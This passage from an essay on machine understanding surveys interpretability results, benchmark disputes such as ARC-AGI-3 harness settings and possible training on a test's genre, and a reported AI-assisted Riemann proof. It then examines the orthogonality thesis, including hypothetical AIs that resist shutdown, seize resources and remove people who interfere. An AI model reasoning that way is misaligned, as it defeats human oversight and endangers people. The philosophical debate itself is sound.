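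On the dial just described, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network avoids this problem by using five dials on which each number turns 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. The table shows the scores if all five dials count equally.

| Speed of dial | Score for 13 | Score for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
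| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the five speeds from the network's calculations, and its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other speeds instead, performance improved slightly.

The researchers could also follow how the rule replaced the table. Their training procedure penalised large internal settings, which favoured the rule because it needs smaller settings than thousands of memorised sums do. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The rule gradually formed between then and pass 9,400, but accuracy on sums outside the training set stayed low because the memorised sums were still interfering. Accuracy jumped when the penalty removed them, and the jump didn't happen without the penalty or something like it. In effect, a network that started as LOOK-UP turned into something like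 EQUATION.

This is good evidence for the link Wilkenfeld proposes between compression and understanding, at least for a subject as tidy as modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures relies on the same trigonometric identities.

### A map with impossible streets

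Predicting legal moves can be a weak test of whether a model has learned how a world is arranged. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

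They propose two stricter tests that compare longer sequences. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, a program with a proper map must allow exactly the same onward journeys after both. If the routes end at different corners, the program must recognise which journeys are possible from one corner but not from the other. Neither test requires a probe, since both use only the sequences that the program accepts.

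Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned each ride into a list of directions, such as "east, north", on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two points, others from slightly varied routes or random ones. The networks chose a possible turn nearly 100% of the time and could usually find the shortest route. Their internal states also appeared to record the taxi's location, so the networks would have done well on a probe too.

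The networks did badly on the stricter tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each network's directions, it looked little like Manhattan, with streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Because of these flaws, the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A driver who has memorised many routes without learning the map has the same trouble when a road is closed.

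Othello models also did poorly on these tests, but this is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings. The probes show that the model represents the board and uses that representation, while the stricter tests show that the representation isn't fully consistent. A model may track the board well enough to choose a legal next move and still treat the same board differently when a different order of moves led to it.

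### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. An astronomer can use either account to predict where Mars will be next month, but Newton's also applies to cannonballs and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity.

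Their method assumes that how a network extrapolates from a few examples reveals the structure it relies on. They gave the network a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined its other predictions. If it relied on Newton's law, those predictions should have followed the law. The network predicted orbits very accurately, but the forces it predicted were wrong. When the researchers used symbolic regression to find a formula that fitted those forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

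*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why the law failed to emerge, reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained on up to 20 billion tokens, so too little data is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is that predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Training pushed the single-layer network towards the rule for addition, because its table didn't help with new sums and the penalty discouraged keeping it. Finding Newton's law would bring little benefit to a network that already predicts orbits well.

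The missing law matters because Vafa and others found that networks that did better on their test also learned new tasks in the same field better. By Woodward's standard, the orbit network can predict where a planet will go next but can't correctly predict the force on it if it were somewhere else. The network's defenders could still point out that Kepler understood something about planets without having Newton's law.

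### How a large model adds

Each of these networks learned from one kind of data. Most were small, and researchers built them to study. A commercial language model learns from a large part of the internet, so it may not need to work out every subject as thoroughly as one network worked out 12,769 sums, and it may not have the capacity to.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together the evidence on larger systems, much of it from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's internal state that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and under various descriptions, or when the model received a picture of it. Only inputs involving the bridge produced the pattern's strongest activity. When the researchers fixed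 the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

A year later the company's researchers traced which internal components contributed to particular answers. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 in several ways at once. One component estimates the total at about 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third that its last two digits are 95. These signals reinforce one another to produce 95. The model finds the last digit by adding as if on a clock with ten hours, a method closely related to the single-layer network's. Other researchers have also found that large models add by using several such clocks.

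This differs from the procedure children learn at school, where they add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1. Beckmann and Queloz call the model's method a "bag of tricks". But an estimate and a last digit are both facts about the sum, and people who are good at mental arithmetic also use them to check their answers. Sceptics have a better example in logic. Researchers have found a component in language models that checks the form of an argument, but other components, which respond to its content, can override it. One valid argument is that all apples are "vegetations" and all "vegetations" are institutions, so some apples are institutions. A model is less likely to accept this than an equally valid argument with sensible premises.

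In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to separate a language model's general mechanisms from its memorised material by removing the internal settings that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text word for word and at answering questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that large models contain both memorised material and general methods, and that researchers can partly separate them.

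Tracing of this kind still covers only a small part of what large models do. Keller and Eisenmann report in a July 2026 survey that language models contain circuits that support multi-step reasoning, but they judge that methods for explaining models are still far from accounting for all their abilities. Claude 3.5 is also several generations old, and its successors may add numbers differently.

### Three levels of understanding

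Beckmann and Queloz start from the usual idea that to understand is to see connections, and distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects. In *conceptual understanding*, it connects many descriptions of one thing by representing them with a single internal feature. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, it connects features to represent facts, and in the best cases updates them as things change. In *principled understanding*, it connects many facts through one compact method that generates them.

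They place the Golden Gate Bridge feature at the first of these levels, the Othello board at the second and the rule for modular addition at the third. The other results also fit these definitions, though less neatly.

| Level | Where studies found it | Where it was partial or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet | |
| State of the world | The Othello board | The taxi networks, which tracked their position on an incoherent map |
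| Principled | Modular addition | Claude 3.5's mixture of ways to add, and the orbit network, which had no law behind its predictions |

An advantage of the scheme is that it allows for a model that reaches one level in a subject and fails at the next. But it also weakens the word "understanding". People would normally say that someone who recognises the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions knows which bridge it is, and a critic may feel that only the third level deserves to be called understanding. Beckmann and Queloz themselves limit what the third level shows. The model formed its rule for modular addition during training, and the rule was then fixed, which is different from finding the principle behind a new kind of problem on the spot.

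### What a sceptic and a defender can claim

A defender of machine understanding can fairly say that a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence sometimes learns more than which items go together. The Othello model was given no description of the board, yet it formed an internal representation of one and used it to predict moves. The addition network replaced its table of memorised answers with a rule. These cases refute the general claim that such training can't lead to a world model, and they are further evidence that such models differ from Block's table.

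A sceptic can fairly say that this doesn't carry over to any particular subject a chatbot discusses. The taxi networks gave good directions without a coherent map, and the orbit network gave good predictions without the right law, so a chatbot's fluent answer about medicine or economics is weak evidence that it has an internal model of the subject. Othello has 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model can track the wider world in the same way. They add that when a large model answers correctly, we can't tell from the answer whether it used a general method or many shortcuts, which is a reason to trust it less than a person with the same record. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for simpler explanations.

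These two positions are compatible, and more research on particular models can show how far each holds. A deeper objection is that researchers may be mistaking structure for understanding. A climate model has no variable for the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. A suitable program could still detect the jet stream in the model's numbers, and nobody thinks the model understands it. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello model's internal representation of the board is different, because simple probes can read it, its layout partly resembles the real grid, and changing it changes the model's moves.

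Being able to change the network's moves by altering its internal state is not decisive, because altering the simulated jet stream in a climate model would change its forecast too. The ease of reading the board from the network is a better reply to the sceptic, since it suggests that training produced something close to an explicit record of each square. But a sceptic can accept this and still deny that having and using such a record amounts to understanding. Searle would deny it because the record is still made of symbols, and Haugeland because the network doesn't care who wins.

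## How tests of understanding have fared

Researchers can trace only a small part of what a large model does, so most claims about what models understand rest on tests. A test score is evidence of understanding in the way a driving test is evidence of safe driving. The examiner watches for forty minutes and infers how the candidate will drive for years. The inference works because we know how people fail. For example, almost everyone who can parallel park perfectly also knows what a red light means.

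Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, made this thought precise. Let $f^*$ be the correct way of applying a concept, and $F_h$ the set of all the ways in which people apply or misapply it. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone set* if a person can get all of them right only by having the concept right:

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

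Suppose people misunderstand leap years in only two ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year. Others know that century years are exceptions, but not that every fourth century year is a leap year after all. The first group gets 1900 wrong and the second gets 2000 wrong, so asking about those two years is enough to test a person. A program trained on text that often repeats the facts about 1900 and 2000 might answer both correctly and then call 2023 a leap year, a mistake no examiner would think to check for. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

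A model can pass a test without understanding by memorising answers, and keeping the exact questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a yearly competition, describes "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well because it already knows the kind of puzzle. The puzzles are coloured grids that the testers present as numbers. One Gemini model referred to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

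A badly made test can give a misleading score even when the program hasn't memorised any answers. If 90 of the 100 arguments in a test are sound, a program that calls every argument sound scores 90%.

### Defining a concept and misusing it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

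The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score 1, so 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that broke it, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The weak point is the assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it. Pritchard's boy could repeat "faulty wiring" to his friends but couldn't do anything with it, and students recite definitions in the same way. But the study also included a test that involves no comparison with people. A model was asked for an example of a concept and later asked whether its own example fit the concept. The rate at which models contradicted themselves ranged from near 0 for some reasoning models to 0.64 for GPT-4o, again on a scale where 1 is guessing.

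All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the low rates for reasoning models suggest that the problem was already shrinking in some systems. The evidence on newer models is less systematic. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measured rate, but a test designed for people would not detect this kind of mismatch.

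### Persuading without following the argument

Turing's oral exam assumes that someone who can keep up a discussion understands it. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 51 informal debates on topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. A person debated ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo in 38 of them, and two models debated each other in the other 13. In 28 of the debates with people, GPT-4 Turbo also had a set of rules for debating. Of the participants who faced this version, 11% (about three people) said they had changed their minds. Participants rated its persuasive skill 3.8 out of 5.

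Five professional annotators then assessed the transcripts. They judged whether each argument gave reasons, whether these were relevant, how strong the argument was and who won. Four other models did the same: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1. On one question GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 81% of the time, but agreement can come from luck, as with the program that calls everything sound. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

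$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. For the program that calls everything sound, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. The annotators' agreement with each other on the arguments was 0.86, using a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6. de Wynter and Yuan summarise this as near-chance agreement, which is fair to Phi-3.5 on several questions and harsh on GPT-4o at its best.

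The models often denied that an argument gave any reasons when the annotators had found some. They also contradicted themselves more often than the annotators did, naming the player with the higher total for argument strength as the winner 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the annotators. The two reasoning models did worst, at 37% for o3-mini and 35% for DeepSeek R1.

The study doesn't quite show that a system can persuade without understanding, because different models did the debating and the judging. De Wynter and Yuan separated the roles so that no model would favour its own arguments. People also found it hard to pick a winner, as the annotators' agreement on the winner was only 0.41. The study appeared in July 2026, but its newest models are from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether current ones would fail.

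### Games without instructions

A better test would use problems that nobody could have prepared for, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, the third series, a player gets a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

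These scores are not the share of games a model solves. For each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human's actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

where the human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A total of 25% could therefore come from a model that solves everything at half the human's speed, or from one that solves about a quarter of the levels at full speed and fails the rest.

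The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the model's own work. A model plays through a *harness*, software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. With a harness that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The understanding came from the people who wrote the harness, much as the intelligence of Block's table belongs to its programmers.

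ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, therefore uses a standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI objected that this made its models look worse than they were. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the company's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with two general settings switched on. One retains the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the test but accepting settings available to every customer, provided that the company reports them and their cost.

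In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both arrangements. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports newer figures, which the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
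| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra's two figures come from different reasoning-time settings. At "high" it scored 54.8% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's context management, and at "max" it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference with context management, but on the standard harness it raised the score from 38.6% at "medium" to 62.7% at "max". Astra could evidently work out the games, and most of what it lost on the standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning. A chess player who forgot all her thoughts after every move would also play worse, but nobody would conclude that she didn't understand chess. Chollet's side can answer that a player who has grasped the rules of a small game should be able to write them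 on a card. The two figures describe different systems, the model with its notes and the model with its memory, which is why Chen, Grimm and colleagues insist on specifying the system before asking what it understands.

How Astra played the games is better evidence of understanding than its score. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its rules and shorthand come close to the compact representation that Wilkenfeld requires for understanding.

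It is less certain whether the games were new to the models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of game. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. These accounts include no similar comparison for Astra, so familiarity may explain some of its success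 too.

AI systems can now also solve most of the older series, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% a year later, running offline on open-source AI. A program with 76 million internal settings, tiny by current standards, reached 35.69% on the public puzzles after its developers trained it from scratch. Such a small program can hardly have learned much else, so success at these puzzles doesn't require the broad competence that people tend to infer from it. ARC Prize plans a fourth series for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

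### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics provides problems whose solutions no model can have memorised, because nobody has solved them. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, which would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the ones before.

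Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the proved statement is the one that mathematicians care about. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore reports four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the checkers' results don't depend on a language model's judgement. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general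 acceptance before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

Other recent claims are less secure. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* cover two separate results on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covers proofs that some expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently.

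| Result | Announced in 2026 | State of the checks in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI) | September | Mathematicians were still examining it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Several independent checkers accepted the whole proof, and experts had vetted the statement |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | The team had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof needs |
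| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic and OpenAI, separately) | 23 November | Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but there was no documented full review by mathematicians |

The Riemann proof rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that models only return what people have written. Another is that Claude found the proof by brute search. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares its approach to that of Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching more moves than any person could. Zador is a neuroscientist and warns that he is no mathematician, but the comparison is partly apt, because Lean rejects every faulty step and a model can make thousands of failed attempts. But Lean doesn't show which valid steps lead towards a proof. If a proof took 100 steps with 10 valid options at each, there would be $10^{100}$ routes, far too many to search without some way to tell promising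 directions from useless ones. Some of that guidance came from Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Mathematicians disagree about whether the ideas in the Riemann proof are new. Zador writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result. But he is quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* as thinking, at first glance, that the Riemann proof was completely different.

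People, meanwhile, are in the position of the boy who knows on good authority that faulty wiring burned down the house. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered the mathematics around his own proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede conclude in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it isn't really a proof, because a proof should be something people can share and learn from. This definition concerns what a proof gives to people, so even if one accepts it, Claude might still understand an argument that no person has read.

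Hills's abilities suggest testing whether Claude can explain the main ideas to a specialist, say where the argument would fail if an assumption changed, and use the method on a related problem. The proof does also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the 17.4 million lines to 76,000. On Wilkenfeld's account, this might count as progress towards understanding if the cuts brought out the structure of the argument and didn't just remove repetition.

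### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Months before most of these results, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that it does. They propose holding machines to the same standards as people, using increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, who summarises the argument for the University of California, describes three tiers. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen, Belkin and colleagues hold that language models had met the first two. For the first, they cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. They add that general intelligence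 doesn't require superhuman ability.

ARC Prize's standard leads to a different verdict. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Less than two months after the article appeared, the best models scored under 1% on games that untrained people solved, which was strong evidence that the models lacked something. That evidence is now much weaker, though ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had reached general intelligence. The Riemann proof is a candidate for Chen, Belkin and colleagues' third tier, if the credit goes to Claude alone rather than to Claude, Alpöge and Lean together.

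Mancoridis and colleagues had published a deeper objection the year before. An Olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's abilities because someone who wins one can also do the easier things that nobody bothers to test. It is weaker evidence of a machine's abilities if they are distributed differently. Chen, Belkin and colleagues could reply that human abilities are uneven too, and that we don't call a brilliant mathematician unintelligent for misreading simple requests. But we know from long experience which gaps to expect in a mathematician. For a machine, examiners would have to test the easy things as well, starting with whether it can use the concepts it defines.

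## Whether the argument for danger uses two meanings of "intelligence"

Judging how intelligent machines are matters partly because some people expect very intelligent ones to endanger the human race. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

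In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be docile. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

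Bostrom added that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of π has reason to stay switched on, get more computers and remove anyone who might interfere, so it could be dangerous without disliking people.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, condense this line of thought into two premises and a conclusion:

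1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think each premise is true if "intelligence" is read in the right way, but that the two premises need different readings. Similarly, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" means "not heavy" in the first claim and "pale" in the second.

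In the first premise, "superintelligent" means, as Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is the general intelligence that people have, in a greater degree. But when Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence. An agent with only this kind of intelligence would find ways to reach a goal without asking whether the goal was worth reaching.

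### Two attempts to use a single meaning

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis implies that a mind far better than ours in virtually every domain could keep any goal at all. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, because people think about their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to make paperclips could come to see it as a waste of a life. If people can do this, a mind far better than ours should be able to do it too.

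The argument could also use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, already has superhuman skill of this kind but is not dangerous, since it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and perhaps that killing all humans is the safest way to get them.

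Müller and Cannon write that this computer no longer treats chess as a matter of moves on a board. They compare it to a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war, whereas a foot soldier only looks for good ways to carry out an order. A machine that can step outside a problem as the general does has something close to general intelligence, and they see no reason why it should be unable to think about its own goals. If it were unable to, an advanced Go program could think "I cannot win if someone turns me off" but not "some things are more important than winning at Go".

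The general can also be an example against Müller and Cannon. She gives up a battle to win the war, and she may do so brilliantly without asking whether the war is just. Omohundro's computer likewise finds new means to the same end. Searching more widely for means is a different ability from judging the end. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, can search for means without being confined to a board game, but it can't question the reward it pursues. Müller and Cannon accept that agents like AIXI have no room to revise their goals. They could reply that AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and that a machine people could build would become as capable only by learning to reflect on everything, including its goals. That would be a claim about how minds work, and showing that the word "intelligence" is ambiguous can't establish it.

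### Whether reflection gives a reason to change

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He went through the four reasons Müller and Cannon had listed why a superintelligent AI might keep a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon had rejected all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

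| Why the AI might keep its goal | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | Impossible, because a superintelligence can do whatever thinking we can |
| It can reflect but doesn't | It probably would sometimes, but how often is an open question and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but doesn't revise its goals | True except in rare situations |
| It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve |

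The third answer matters most. Suppose a paperclip maximiser asks whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a standard to compare the goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips. If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a million from turning to conservation, it will keep its goal, and it will have reflected on the question without making a mistake.

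Häggström describes an exception in which the paperclip maximiser does change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and can read its goal. The captor promises a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. Otherwise it will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser agrees to stop caring about paperclips because accepting the offer leads to more of them.

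The same calculation shows when the maximiser would refuse. Suppose it trusts the promise but doubts the threat, and expects that refusing would let it make $10^{18}$ paperclips if the threat is a bluff and none if it is real. If $p$ is the probability that the threat is real, refusing is worth $(1-p) \times 10^{18}$ paperclips on average, so the maximiser gives in only if $p$ is above 90%. Häggström notes that the result also depends on which theory of rational choice the machine follows, since on one theory it might refuse to be blackmailed so as to be the kind of agent that nobody bothers to blackmail.

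The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser, being so clever, couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which his critics doubt.

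People are the only evidence either side has about how general intelligence treats its goals, and they are hard to interpret. Someone brought up to make paperclips who gives it up at twenty may have revised a final goal. Or they may only ever have wanted their parents' approval, and found a better way to get it or stopped needing it. Häggström suggests that our goals are flexible because we don't know what we want, and that a machine with a clear goal would not have this confusion. Bostrom also thinks our goals often drift because we don't know precisely what they are, but he gives an example that is harder to explain this way. People who don't much like children sometimes decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They are choosing to acquire a new final goal, though arguably they do so to get something they already want, such as becoming a parent.

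The thought that "some things are more important than winning at Go" is also ambiguous. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. It could also consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe that. If "bad" can only mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the program is right to conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself.

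Other defenders of the standard argument have tried to show how such a focus would feel to the agent. Suppose you are certain that everyone you love is in a hidden prison, that the people around you are unfeeling simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if White wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe the player with the black stones and guard against being removed from the game. You would be as single-minded as the machine, and nobody could fairly call you stupid. But you would care about the game only because of the prisoners. The case shows that an intelligent agent can do whatever it takes to win, but not whether the agent would still value winning for its own sake after reflecting on it.

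Even if reflection always led to a better goal, a machine could pursue Go for a very long time before it reflected on whether Go mattered, and people might not survive that long.

### Whether reason can judge ends

Häggström's account of the paperclip maximiser assumes that an agent can judge a goal only by the goals it already has. David Hume held a similar view. He thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, and that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself tells us what we ought to do, and that a more rational being would see this more clearly and be more strongly moved by it. If Kant is right, the maximiser has a reason to change its goal whatever it wants, but if Hume is right, it has none.

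The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show how reason could provide such a standard. He argued that anyone who acts needs freedom and well-being, so they must claim a right to both. Since they claim this right only because they are an agent, consistency requires them to respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent. A paperclip maximiser also needs to be free to act, but it could want others to leave it alone without believing that they *ought* to, much as a chess player wants her opponent to blunder without thinking he has a duty to. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to respect the freedom and well-being of others.

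Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent, it might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Or it might be excellent at planning but unable to fully grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday he would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

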